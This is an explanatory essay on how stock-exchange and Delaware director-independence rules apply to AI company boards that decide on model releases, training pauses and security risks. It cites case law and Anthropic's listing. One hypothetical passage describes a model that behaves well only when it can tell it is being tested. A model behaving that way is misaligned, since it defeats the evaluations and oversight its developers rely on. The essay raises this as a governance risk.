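# Judging whether a director is independent enough to oversee catastrophic risk at an AI company

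## Company boards, independence and decisions that could harm everyone

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. An independent director is a board member who, in the company's judgement, has no ties that would bias their decisions, and most large American companies now fill most of their board seats with independent directors. The rules for choosing them were developed around money and family. They cover who pays the director, who employs the director's relatives, and who does business with the director's firm. Boards of companies that build advanced AI may have to decide whether to release, or keep training, a system that could kill or injure large numbers of people who own no shares. This strains the rules, because a director can satisfy all of them and still be the wrong person to make that decision.

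### What a board does and what directors owe

Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the American state where many public companies have their legal home. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, managers run the company and the directors meet occasionally to direct them. Directors normally act by majority vote, may delegate powers to a committee of directors, and may rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

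*The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, says a board's main jobs include setting long-term plans and hiring and firing the top executives. OpenAI's directors fired the company's chief executive in November 2023, but he returned four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and keep their own interests out of their decisions. It also forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what managers give them. Judges enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence, and a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones.

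Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges will not second-guess a board's decision, however badly it turned out, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they made it carefully and in good faith. That is sensible for the launch of a new phone, since shareholders want directors to take risks. But the rule also covers decisions that could kill strangers, so the definition of a conflict helps determine whether a court will second-guess those too.

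An executive director also works for the company as a manager; the chief executive usually has a seat. An outside director has no management job there, but need not be independent. For example, a partner in the law firm that handles the company's lawsuits counts as an outsider if she has never worked for the company, but her firm's income depends on the goodwill of the managers she oversees. A retired hospital administrator with no dealings with the company would probably count as both outside and independent. Many outside directors used to lack independence. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, cites a survey of the late 1970s in which nearly 30% of "outside" directors at large companies had ties that ruled it out.

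### The public benefit corporation

Under ordinary company law, directors act for the company and its shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company, to name at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI's commercial arm both took this form.

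The statute sets no weights for the balance. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people affected, and those people, including anyone the company's model injures, cannot enforce the balancing, whatever other claims they may have. Only shareholders can sue over it, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, $2 million is a tiny stake, so investors can meet the threshold fairly easily. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares does not by itself make the director conflicted, unless it would do so at an ordinary company.

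A director of a public benefit corporation may refuse a profitable release for the sake of people outside the company, but very little in the statute compels her to do so.

### Where independent directors came from

The case for independent directors starts from scattered ownership. A big listed company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, none with enough at stake to monitor the managers closely, so the managers can run the company for their own comfort. Shareholders elect a board to watch the managers for them.

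In the 1950s, Gordon writes, chief executives largely chose their own directors (senior managers, the company's banker, its outside lawyer) and wanted advice from them, not scrutiny. Only about 20% of directors at large companies were independent. Managers also did not see themselves as working only for shareholders. In a 1961 survey of 1,700 executives, about 83% agreed that it was unethical to act for shareholders alone and not also for employees and consumers.

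Two shocks in the 1970s discredited the advisory board. The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt after its directors, who knew little of its troubles, approved more than $100 million in dividends in two years. Then, after the Watergate scandal, investigators uncovered illegal campaign contributions and probable foreign bribes. More than 50 companies faced prosecution or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, and another 400 admitted wrongdoing. Most outside directors had known nothing about it. The term "independent director" came into use that decade for someone who would monitor managers instead of advising them. In *Variations in Director Independence Standards*, a 2024 survey of the rules, the corporate lawyer Holly Gregory also traces the rise of independent directors to the bribery scandals.

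Until the 2000s, companies appointed independent directors largely by custom. Lawyers' associations and big investors favored them, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) required them only on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. In response to the collapse of Enron in 2001 and the WorldCom accounting scandal of 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for audit committees, and the NYSE proposed that independent directors make up a majority of the whole board. The SEC (2003) approved that rule, and a similar one from the Nasdaq exchange, on 4 November. By 2005 independent directors held about 75% of the seats at large companies. Gregory gives a more recent average of 85% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

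According to Gordon, corporate leaders backed tighter independence rules partly to head off legislation, and accountants' failures contributed more to the Enron scandal than any shortage of independent directors. The studies Gordon surveys also do not find that independent boards make companies perform noticeably better. Gordon's explanation is that researchers compared one company with another, whereas the benefit comes from committing all companies at once to shareholder value. That may be right, but it is hard to test, and it is a claim about shareholders. The studies looked at company performance, dismissals of chief executives, takeovers, pay and financial fraud, but not at harm to people outside the company.

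On Gordon's reading, independent directors hold managers to shareholders' objectives, rather than the managers' own interests or those of other groups such as employees. The reform was not meant to give the public a voice on the board, though a reader might expect that from the word "independent".

### Risk to the company and risk to everyone else

In business, an existential risk is one that could destroy the company, such as a lawsuit, a lost market or a shortage of cash. Researchers who study threats to humanity use the term for human extinction, or for a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. An AI company could go bankrupt and could also endanger people everywhere, so its directors may use "existential" for either risk.

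In the papers it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The warning appears among the risk factors, where a company lists what could make its shares a bad investment. That section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that too little of the section concerns anyone other than investors, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

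A decision can carry a much smaller financial risk for shareholders than for everyone as a whole, as some invented figures show. Suppose a release would earn a company worth $1 trillion a profit of $10 billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose only their investment, so their expected loss is a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, and the release leaves them $9 billion ahead. The expected loss to everyone is $50 billion, five times the profit. A director working honestly and only for the shareholders' financial return would vote for the release, even if she had no ties to the managers.

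A long halt to training might also be what outsiders need even though it would ruin the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own. If so, a director who saw her job as keeping the company alive would treat such a halt as the main danger.

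Shareholders' interests often overlap with the public's. Shareholders would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and large investment funds own a slice of the whole economy, so a disaster that wrecked other companies would hurt them. Even a much smaller disaster could bring lawsuits and regulation that sink the company, which gives a board that protects the company reason to prevent it. Directors also may not break the law for profit, so they must follow whatever safety rules lawmakers have already passed. But the interests stop overlapping when the harm is unlikely, enormous, lawful and would fall mostly on other people. Some decisions about advanced AI plausibly fit that description.

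Independence from managers is still useful, because a board must be able to refuse a chief executive who badly wants to win a race. But some AI companies don't fit the old picture of weak, scattered owners and strong managers. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026. A director loyal to the company's most powerful shareholders is therefore loyal to its founders.

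### Decisions that can reach the board

A catastrophic-risk decision is a board decision that could cause mass harm to people outside the company. The most familiar is whether to release a model. Suppose a finished model has passed the company's safety tests, but two of the testers still think it could give an amateur step-by-step instructions for making a pathogen, and customers are waiting. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. This committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

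It is less clear that such a question would go to Anthropic's board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, finds that the filing shows who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate that the company defer to its board on such matters.

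Pausing training raises a different difficulty because, unlike a release, a training run already under way doesn't need anyone's approval to continue. Halfway through an expensive run, for example, researchers might find that the model behaves well only when it can tell that they are testing it. Stopping for two months to find out why would waste rented computing power and give rivals a lead. If the board never hears of the problem, it has in effect let the run continue.

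A board may also accept a security weakness. For example, the head of security might report that a foreign intelligence service could probably steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and that fixing the weakness would slow research for six months. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Directors who accept the weakness have therefore made a decision about catastrophic risk, even if the board records it as a decision about IT spending.

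A power to halt releases does not obviously cover models used only inside the company. A company might judge a model too dangerous to sell but still set thousands of copies to work writing code and designing the next model, where no customer sees it and no outside reviewer tries it.

### Independent of whom?

The NYSE and Nasdaq independence rules (the "exchange tests") focus mainly on a director's relationship with management. In its proposal, which the SEC published for comment as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003), the NYSE explained that "the concern is independence from management" and that even a large shareholding would not by itself disqualify a director. The tests do not focus on independence from other directors or large shareholders, Gregory notes, while Delaware courts also consider friendships and the particular decision in dispute.

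Anthropic also addresses independence through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, and Anthropic describes them as independent of management and investors. But the directors they elect may still own shares in the company.

Whether a director is independent also depends on the decision. A director who owns $20 million of the company's shares and barely knows the chief executive is a good judge of the chief executive's pay, since overpaying costs her money. But when the board votes on a release that could double the share price, she could gain $20 million if it is approved. When the board reviews a security weakness, her shares may matter less than her long friendship with the security chief who missed it. Before each vote, anyone who drafts, applies or challenges a finding about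 her independence needs to ask whom she is independent of and for which decision.

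## Running the stock exchange tests

A listed company's board normally applies the exchange tests to each director once a year, and the same tests and result apply whether the board is voting on a dividend or on releasing a model. Both exchanges still require a majority of directors to be independent, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's chart of the rules.

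The NYSE's tests are in section 303A.02 of its rulebook and Nasdaq's are in rule 5605(a)(2). Both list ties that automatically disqualify a director from being counted as independent. If she has none of them, the board must still decide whether anything else compromises her independence. Boards sensibly check the listed ties first, since they cannot find a director independent if she has one.

### The automatic bars

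The bars at the two exchanges are similar but not identical. Going by the rulebook of the NYSE (2026) and, for Nasdaq, Cooley's *Comparison of Nasdaq and NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements*, another law firm's guide, a director is not independent in any of these cases:

| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the company | She works there, or did within the last three years | Same |
| Relative's job | A relative is an executive officer there, or was within the last three years | Same |
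| Pay from the company | She or a relative received more than $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years, not counting board fees or most pensions | Same limit, with slightly different exclusions |
| Audit firm | She works for the company's auditor, or a relative is a partner there or works on the company's audit; or either of them worked on that audit within the last three years | She or a relative is a partner in the outside auditor, or worked on the company's audit there within the last three years |
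| Linked pay committees | She or a relative is, or was within the last three years, an executive officer of another company while a present executive officer of the listed company sat on its pay committee | She or a relative is an executive officer of another organisation, and an executive officer of the listed company sat on its pay committee within the last three years |
| Business payments | She works for, or a relative is an executive officer of, a company that paid or received more than $1 million or 2% of its own revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years | She or a relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation, and payments either way exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, in this financial year or any of the last three |

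A "relative" is a spouse, a parent, child or sibling (including by marriage), or anyone else who shares the director's home, apart from domestic staff. A cousin or romantic partner who lives elsewhere does not count. The NYSE also lets a board ignore a former spouse once the divorce is final.

The look-back period starts on the day the tie ends. An engineer who left an AI company on 1 March 2024 could not count as independent there until 1 March 2027. From then on she could, even if she had kept all her shares and most of her friends still worked at the company. Both exchanges make an exception for former interim chief executives, though Nasdaq's applies only if the job lasted no more than a year.

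The bar on linked pay committees applies if, for example, the chief executive of an AI company sits on a drug company's pay committee and the drug company's chief executive sits on the AI company's board. Each could reward the other for being agreeable, so the drug company's chief executive cannot count as independent at the AI company.

The $120,000 limit still allows a director to receive substantial pay for other work. A safety researcher who advises the company for $10,000 a month passes, because she receives exactly $120,000 a year and the test excludes only directors who receive more. Her board fees do not count toward the limit, however large they are.

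### Two worked examples

Suppose an AI company pays a cloud supplier $7 billion a year for computing power. The supplier has annual revenue of $400 billion, and one of its engineers, who is not an executive, sits on the AI company's board. The NYSE limit for these payments is 2% of the supplier's revenue, or $8 billion, so the engineer passes.

Nasdaq's limit on business payments does not apply to ordinary employees. Even if she were the supplier's chief executive, the limit would be 5% of $400 billion, or $20 billion.

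The result under Nasdaq's test also depends on which company pays the other. Suppose the supplier instead pays the AI company $7 billion a year to use its models, and the AI company has revenue of $50 billion. The NYSE still measures the payments against the supplier's revenue, so the limit stays at $8 billion and anyone from the supplier passes. Nasdaq measures them against the recipient's revenue, so the limit is $2.5 billion. The supplier's chief executive would now fail Nasdaq's test, though the engineer would not.

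A percentage limit is a reasonable test of whether a director's employer needs the company's business. If a stationery firm earned half its income from one customer, its owner would hesitate to oppose that customer's managers. But 2% of a very large company's revenue is more than most companies earn in total. The $7 billion might well be the AI company's largest expense, and a long halt to training could eliminate much of it. That loss might matter more to the engineer's own division than to the supplier as a whole.

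The NYSE bar also applies only to her current employer. If she resigned from the supplier the day before joining the board, the company would not have to count the payments under this test.

Now suppose a director heads a small research charity whose annual budget and revenue are both $5 million, $3 million of which the AI company donates. If the donations stopped, she would probably have to close most of the charity. Yet the NYSE's rules do not automatically disqualify her as independent, because they do not count gifts to tax-exempt organisations as business payments. The $120,000 limit does not apply either, because her salary comes from the charity rather than the company.

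If the board finds her independent, the company must publish the donations, because they exceed $1 million in a single year. The NYSE also reminds boards to consider whether such a relationship is material, which leaves the decision with her fellow directors.

She fails the Nasdaq test. The limit is 5% of the charity's revenue, which comes to $250,000, and the donations are twelve times that. The limit covers gifts, even though the rule refers to payments "for property or services". Nasdaq's interpretive material, IM-5605, expressly applies it to a director who is an executive officer of a charity. The rule also exempts payments under programmes in which a company automatically matches its employees' donations, and that exemption would be largely pointless if gifts did not count.

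The difference could matter because a company that wants a director who understands AI safety may well look among the heads of small research charities. Neither bar would apply if the chief executive personally gave the $3 million, because both concern payments by the company.

### The board's own finding

A director who passes every automatic test does not yet count as independent. On the NYSE, the board must also find that she has no "material relationship" with the company, either directly or as a partner, shareholder or officer of an organisation that deals with it. The NYSE's examples are commercial, banking, consulting, legal, charitable and family relationships, and it says that boards should consider each one from the organisation's standpoint as well as the director's. A board looking at the cloud engineer should therefore ask how much the $7 billion matters to the supplier. The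 board may decide that the sum matters a great deal, even though it is under the automatic limit.

Nasdaq's wording is looser. A director is not independent if she has a relationship which, in the board's opinion, "would interfere with the exercise of independent judgment". The rule does not specify who the relationship must be with. Read literally, it lets a Nasdaq board refuse to call a director independent because she is close to another director, or to an investor who badly wants a release. Few boards probably read it so broadly, but anyone drafting a stricter policy for an AI company could build on this wording without waiting for the exchange to change it.

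The NYSE has held since 2003 that even a large shareholding does not by itself prevent a director from being independent. Nasdaq, according to Cooley, deliberately left share ownership off its list of disqualifying relationships. A board may still weigh a holding together with other ties, but an investor whose fund owns $5 billion of an AI company's shares can count as independent if nothing else connects her to the company.

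SEC rules then require the company to name the directors it considers independent and to describe, by type, the ties the board considered and judged harmless. Listed companies usually publish this in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote. The statement is a good place to start for anyone who wants to challenge a finding. If it omits a tie the challenger knows about, the board either had not heard of the tie or did not think it worth considering.

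A director can also lose her independence during the year, for instance if her employer signs a large contract with the company. If the cause was beyond her reasonable control and the board no longer has an independent majority, Nasdaq gives the company at least 180 days to restore it, provided the company notifies the exchange immediately. The NYSE has no specific grace period, Weil notes. Neither exchange's independence rules would stop her from voting on a model release in the meantime.

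### Stricter rules for the audit committee

Audit committee members must pass the ordinary tests and also satisfy the SEC's Rule 10A-3, adopted under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Lawyers sometimes call the combined standard "super-independence".

Rule 10A-3 bars an audit committee member from accepting any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, apart from her director's pay and fixed retirement pay for earlier work. The rule has no $120,000 allowance. Fees paid to her husband count as hers, as do fees paid to a law firm, consultancy or investment bank where she is a partner or executive. The rule applies only while she serves on the committee, so it has no look-back period.

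She also cannot be an "affiliated person", which broadly means someone who controls the company or whom the company controls. A director who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of the company's voting shares does not count as one. Above 10%, whether she counts depends on the facts. So a very large shareholding can keep a director off the audit committee, even though it does not rule out ordinary independence.

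Both exchanges require an audit committee of at least three members. Each member must be able to read a balance sheet or, on the NYSE, learn to do so within a reasonable time. Nasdaq also excludes anyone who helped prepare the company's accounts in the past three years.

The test for the pay committee is milder. Its members must be independent, and the board must consider each member's sources of income and any affiliation with the company, but neither automatically disqualifies a member. Independent directors must also control the nomination of new directors.

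No American exchange rule requires a company to have a safety committee or sets a test for who may serve on one. The researcher who earns $10,000 a month from the company could therefore chair its safety committee, and the board could call her independent, even though a single month's fee would bar her from the audit committee.

The ban on fees in Rule 10A-3 applies only to audit committees because Congress was responding to accounting frauds. A company that wants a stricter test for safety decisions could apply the same ban to its safety committee.

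### Controlled companies, and Anthropic

A listed company is "controlled" if a single person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. The NYSE does not require a controlled company to have an independent majority on its board, an independent nominating committee or an independent pay committee. Nasdaq grants the same exemptions. The audit committee rules still apply in full.

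Nasdaq justifies the exemption by arguing that majority shareholders have a right to choose directors and to control decisions such as executives' pay. This argument has some merit at an ordinary family firm, where the owner can dismiss a bad manager and has her own money at stake.

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the shares began trading on Nasdaq, describes Anthropic as a controlled company. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through an entity that owns one special share. Stokel-Walker reports that in director elections those votes decide only three of the seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four.

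The usual justification fits this arrangement badly. The founders cannot fill most of the board's seats, so they lack the control that a majority owner normally has. They also include the managers whom independent directors are supposed to oversee. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

A company can qualify for the exemption without using it. If it uses the exemption, SEC rules require it to say so and explain why it qualifies. A company going public must also identify its independent directors in its prospectus. Anthropic directs investors to "Management" and other sections of the prospectus for more on its status. Anyone assessing Anthropic's board should check there whether the company uses the exemption and which directors it identifies as independent, and check again in each year's proxy statement, because a company can start or stop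 using the exemption.

The automatic bars rule out two of Anthropic's seven directors, whatever the company decides. Dario and Daniela Amodei both work for the company, and they are siblings, so each is also a relative of an executive officer. For a majority of the board to be independent, four of the other five directors would have to be. In April 2026, Anthropic listed those five as Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The board has to apply Nasdaq's tests to a director chosen by the trust in the same way as to any other director.

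Newly listed companies also get time to comply. One member of the audit committee must be independent when trading starts, a majority within 90 days and the whole committee within a year. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so it needs an independent majority by mid-February 2027 and a fully independent committee of at least three by November 2027. If it uses the exemption, Nasdaq's rules guarantee only those three independent directors, and the role the rules guarantee them is overseeing the accounts.

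Foreign companies listed on the NYSE can avoid even more requirements, because the exchange lets most of them follow their home country's practice, apart from some audit committee and disclosure rules.

### The British list

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council publishes for companies with a main listing in London, has a longer list of warning signs. Some resemble the American bars but use different numbers. For example, a former employee has to wait five years instead of three. A material business relationship within the last three years counts against a director, but the Code sets no threshold in money, so the cloud engineer could not rely on the $8 billion limit. Share options, performance-related pay and pay beyond the director's fee also count against her.

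Other items on the list have no American equivalent. A director's independence is in doubt if she has served for more than nine years, represents a significant shareholder, or has significant links with other directors through other companies or bodies. It is also in doubt if she has close family ties with any of the company's directors, senior employees or advisers, even if they are not executive officers.

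If the investor whose fund owns $5 billion of the company's shares sits on the board as the fund's representative, an American board can call her independent without commenting on the size of the stake, but a British board would have to explain why it considers her independent. A British board would also have to explain calling two directors independent if they have a significant link through serving together on the board of a research institute. The item about links between directors might be the most useful on the list for AI companies, where the same few people may serve together on several boards.

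The limit on tenure is less obviously helpful. After nine years a director may have grown too fond of the managers to challenge them, but she may also be the only board member who remembers what the company promised about safety before it had customers.

None of these items automatically disqualifies a director. A British board may still call the director independent if it clearly explains why, and a company that departs from the Code must also give its reasons. A determined board can therefore classify almost anyone as independent, but it has to explain itself publicly. Under the American rules, a listed tie rules the director out, but the board may never consider a tie that isn't on the list.

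### Who checks the answers

A board mostly learns about its directors' ties by asking them. Each year the company's lawyers send every director a questionnaire about jobs, relatives, payments and other boards, and the board bases its findings on the replies. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in 2025 to this reliance on what directors report about themselves.

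The objection is reasonable even if every director is honest. Companies write their questionnaires largely to satisfy the rules, so a director may answer every question truthfully without mentioning that she goes on holiday with the chief executive's family. She may also not know that her brother-in-law's firm won a contract with the company. Her colleagues then vote on her independence, and she votes on theirs. Few directors would tell someone they will work with for the next five years that her judgement looks compromised.

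The exchanges do little checking of their own. Cooley notes that the NYSE requires the chief executive to certify each year that he or she knows of no violation of the governance rules, and requires the company to submit a written affirmation about its directors' independence. Nasdaq relies on the company to report a breach promptly once an executive officer learns of it. Both exchanges therefore depend heavily on the managers from whom the directors are supposed to be independent.

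Even so, there is a good case for rules like the stock exchange tests. A candidate can work out in an afternoon whether she would pass most of them, before she gives up another job to join the board. Investors can use them to compare companies. A chief executive who wants to remove an awkward director cannot easily invent a reason to call her not independent, because the rules are published and most of them depend on dates and sums of money. A vaguer test of character would be much easier to abuse, and a board that investigated its directors' private lives every year would soon have trouble recruiting them. Because expertise is scarce, strict bars on past employment and research funding could also exclude many of the people best able to understand a safety report.

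Clear limits encourage people to stop just short of them, as with the adviser paid $120,000 a year. The board's own finding is meant to deal with such cases, but it depends on the same questionnaires and the same colleagues, so it is weakest in the cases that the automatic bars miss.

Since 2025, passing the tests has given a listed company's director a heightened presumption in Delaware that she is disinterested, which a shareholder who challenges her vote in court must overcome. An occasional mistake is therefore harder to tolerate than it would be if passing only qualified her to help set the chief executive's pay.

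## Asking what a Delaware court would ask

A listed company's board decides once a year whether a director is independent. A Delaware judge considers this only after someone challenges a particular decision, and then asks whether the director could judge that decision fairly. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court framed the inquiry as "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?"

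A director is "interested" in a decision if she stands to gain or lose from it in a way that other shareholders do not, for instance because she is selling the company a building. If her brother is the seller, she may gain nothing from the sale but still lack independence from him. Under Delaware's statute, a director is disinterested only if she has neither problem.

### Naming the conflict

In *The Fetishization of Independence* (2008), the law professor Usha Rodrigues argues that independence has little meaning until someone names the conflict. The stock exchanges treat it as a status that a director has or lacks. In Delaware, Rodrigues writes, nobody can determine whether a director is independent before a conflict arises, because the influence a director must resist differs from one conflict to the next.

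The exchange tests cover money from the company and family ties to its managers, but largely leave out money from the managers themselves. Rodrigues gives the example of the pay committee chairman at UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, who passed the NYSE's tests despite financial ties to the chief executive. But a Delaware judge could consider a chief executive's personal gift to a director's research charity if the director then voted on the chief executive's pay.

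Rodrigues also thinks the rules demand too many independent directors. Having no ties to managers helps when managers' interests clash with shareholders', as they can over the accounts, executives' pay and the choice of new directors. But independence does not make a part-time outsider better than an insider at running a business. Hewlett-Packard's board had seven independent directors, including a well-trained chairwoman, and three current or former executives, yet it still broke down amid leaks and feuds.

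Anyone writing an independence finding for an AI company could start naming the conflict immediately. The case for fewer independent directors is harder to accept, because a company cannot recruit new ones in the week a conflict appears. If testers raise an alarm on Monday about a release due on Friday, the directors already on the board will have to vote. Rodrigues also focuses mainly on conflicts between managers and shareholders, whereas in a catastrophic-risk decision the interests of both groups may conflict with everyone else's.

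### How the question reaches a judge

Many of Delaware's independence rulings come from derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors or managers on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to bypass the board must persuade the judge that at least half the directors could not consider the claim impartially. The judge usually sees only the complaint and some company records, and presumes that each director is independent unless the complaint gives specific reasons for doubt.

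A ruling against a director at this stage means only that the shareholder has raised enough doubt to pursue the case without the board's consent. It does not establish that she was biased or did anything wrong. The cases also tend to concern one especially awkward decision, whether to sue a colleague, and a director who could not make that decision impartially might still vote sensibly on a budget.

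### Stanford professors and wedding guests

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) gives the broadest account of what can bias a director. Shareholders of Oracle, a software company, claimed that four directors had sold more than $930 million of shares knowing that the next results would disappoint. The board asked two newer directors, both professors at Stanford University, to investigate. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the professors produced a 1,110-page report that recommended dropping the claims.

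Neither of the investigating professors needed the accused directors' money, and both had tenure. But one accused director was a Stanford professor who had taught one of them, and another had directed millions of dollars in gifts to Stanford. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had also given Stanford millions and had discussed a scholarship programme there with a proposed budget of $170 million.

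The judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the lawsuit. Oracle's committee had argued that directors lack independence only if an interested person dominates and controls them. Strine answered with an example of two rich brothers who sit on the same board and owe each other nothing. No sensible person would let one investigate the other. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," Strine wrote, and directors belong to institutions where accusing a colleague or a big donor has social consequences. The opinion also lists love, envy and a "guiding creed" as motives, although the ruling did not depend on them.

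A year later, in *Beam*, the Delaware Supreme Court was much less receptive to claims about friendship. A shareholder wanted Martha Stewart's media company to sue Stewart over her sale of ImClone shares. The complaint described one director as Stewart's longstanding friend. They had attended the same wedding reception, and a magazine had written about their friendship. Another director had contacted a publisher, allegedly at Stewart's request, about a biography critical of her. Stewart held 94% of the votes.

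The Delaware Supreme Court found all of this insufficient. A shareholder had to show that the director would be more willing to risk her own reputation than her relationship with Stewart. The judges reasoned that most outside directors have built their careers elsewhere and would be foolish to endanger them for a social acquaintance. That is probably true when the acquaintance is a bridge partner, but it is less obviously true when a director's professional reputation depends on the same people as her friendships.

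The two cases differ partly because the burden of proof fell on different sides. Oracle's committee had the power to end the suit, so it had to prove its own independence, and the shareholders had been able to gather evidence about its members. In *Beam* the shareholder had to raise doubt about the directors' independence before getting such evidence. The Supreme Court acknowledged that this difference alone could decide a case. An AI company could take the stricter approach and require each member of its safety committee to prove her independence, rather than leaving critics to disprove it.

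### A close friend and a shared aeroplane

In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), the Supreme Court gave friendship more weight. A listed energy company had done a deal with a private company that its chairman's family owned. One director had been the chairman's friend for 50 years and worked full-time for a subsidiary of a bank where the chairman was a director and the largest shareholder. The lower court had considered the friendship and the job separately and found neither sufficient to cast doubt on the director's independence. The Supreme Court considered them together and reversed.

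The judges distinguished this close friendship from the "thin social-circle" kind in *Beam*. *Director independence after Zynga*, in Directors & Boards, points out that the judges gave little guidance on telling the two apart. The law firm Faegre Drinker sees the case as a move away from asking only whether a director is "beholden" to someone who can reward or punish her.

The evidence of closeness was more concrete in *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016). Shareholders of Zynga, a maker of online games, objected that the board had let the company's founder, Mark Pincus, and other insiders sell shares shortly before the price fell. One director and her husband co-owned a private plane with Pincus. The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that sharing something so expensive takes close cooperation. This suggested a continuing personal friendship, which was enough to raise a reasonable doubt about her independence.

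Two other Zynga directors were partners in a venture capital firm that had invested in both Zynga and a company co-founded by Pincus's wife. Zynga's board had not classed them as independent under Nasdaq's rules, which gave the court further reason to doubt their independence. In *Independence Issues in the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem*, Emeritz (2017) asks whether judges now see close friendships and networks of repeat players as a particular problem among start-ups and their investors. AI companies often recruit directors from those networks.

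### Blue Bell and the duty to monitor

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products carried the bacterium listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it sold. A shareholder sued the managers and directors.

One director, W.J. Rankin, had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen over 28 years to chief financial officer. The family had also led a fundraising effort that got a college building named after him. The Supreme Court concluded that someone who owed his career to the family might well be unable to decide impartially whether to sue one of its members.

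The lower court had considered Rankin independent partly because he had once voted against the chief executive's wishes on whether one person should be both chief executive and chair of the board. The Supreme Court replied that suing someone is a much bigger step than opposing him on a point of governance. Similarly, an old dissent over office leases is weak evidence that an AI company's director would stand up to the chief executive over a dangerous model.

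The case is better known for its ruling on the duty to monitor. Since *Caremark* (1996), directors in Delaware have had to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and then to pay attention to what it reports. Shareholders rarely win these claims, because they must show bad faith and not just carelessness.

Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was vital to it. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no process that required managers to report problems. Managers had received several worrying inspection results, but nothing in the minutes indicated that the directors heard about them. The court held that the shareholder could proceed with the lawsuit because these facts suggested that the directors had not even tried to monitor the company's central risk. Managers had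 followed many food safety regulations, but that did not excuse the board from setting up its own system.

An AI company's equivalent of listeria might be a model that helps someone make a weapon. The company's directors would be unwise to rely on managers to tell them about such a risk.

Strine, who had refused in 2003 to accept that the Stanford professors were independent, wrote the opinions in *Sanchez*, *Sandys* and *Marchand* as Delaware's chief justice. He retired in 2019. The court's greater attention to friendship and gratitude in those years may therefore have been due in good part to one judge.

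### The heightened presumption

In March 2025 Delaware made such challenges harder with Senate Bill 21, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025). Under section 144(d)(2), a listed company's director gets a heightened presumption that she is disinterested if she is not a party to the deal or other act in question and the board has found that she meets the exchange's independence criteria. If the decision involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply those criteria to her ties with that shareholder.

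A challenger can overcome the presumption only by showing, with "substantial and particularized facts", that the director has a material interest in the decision or a material relationship with someone who does. A material interest is an actual or potential benefit, including avoiding a loss, that shareholders generally do not share and that could reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. A material relationship is a familial, financial, professional or other relationship, including friendship, that could reasonably be expected to affect her judgement.

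The law also provides that nomination or election by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence against a director's independence. A challenger would therefore need to show more than that Anthropic's founders elected the director to one of the three seats they control.

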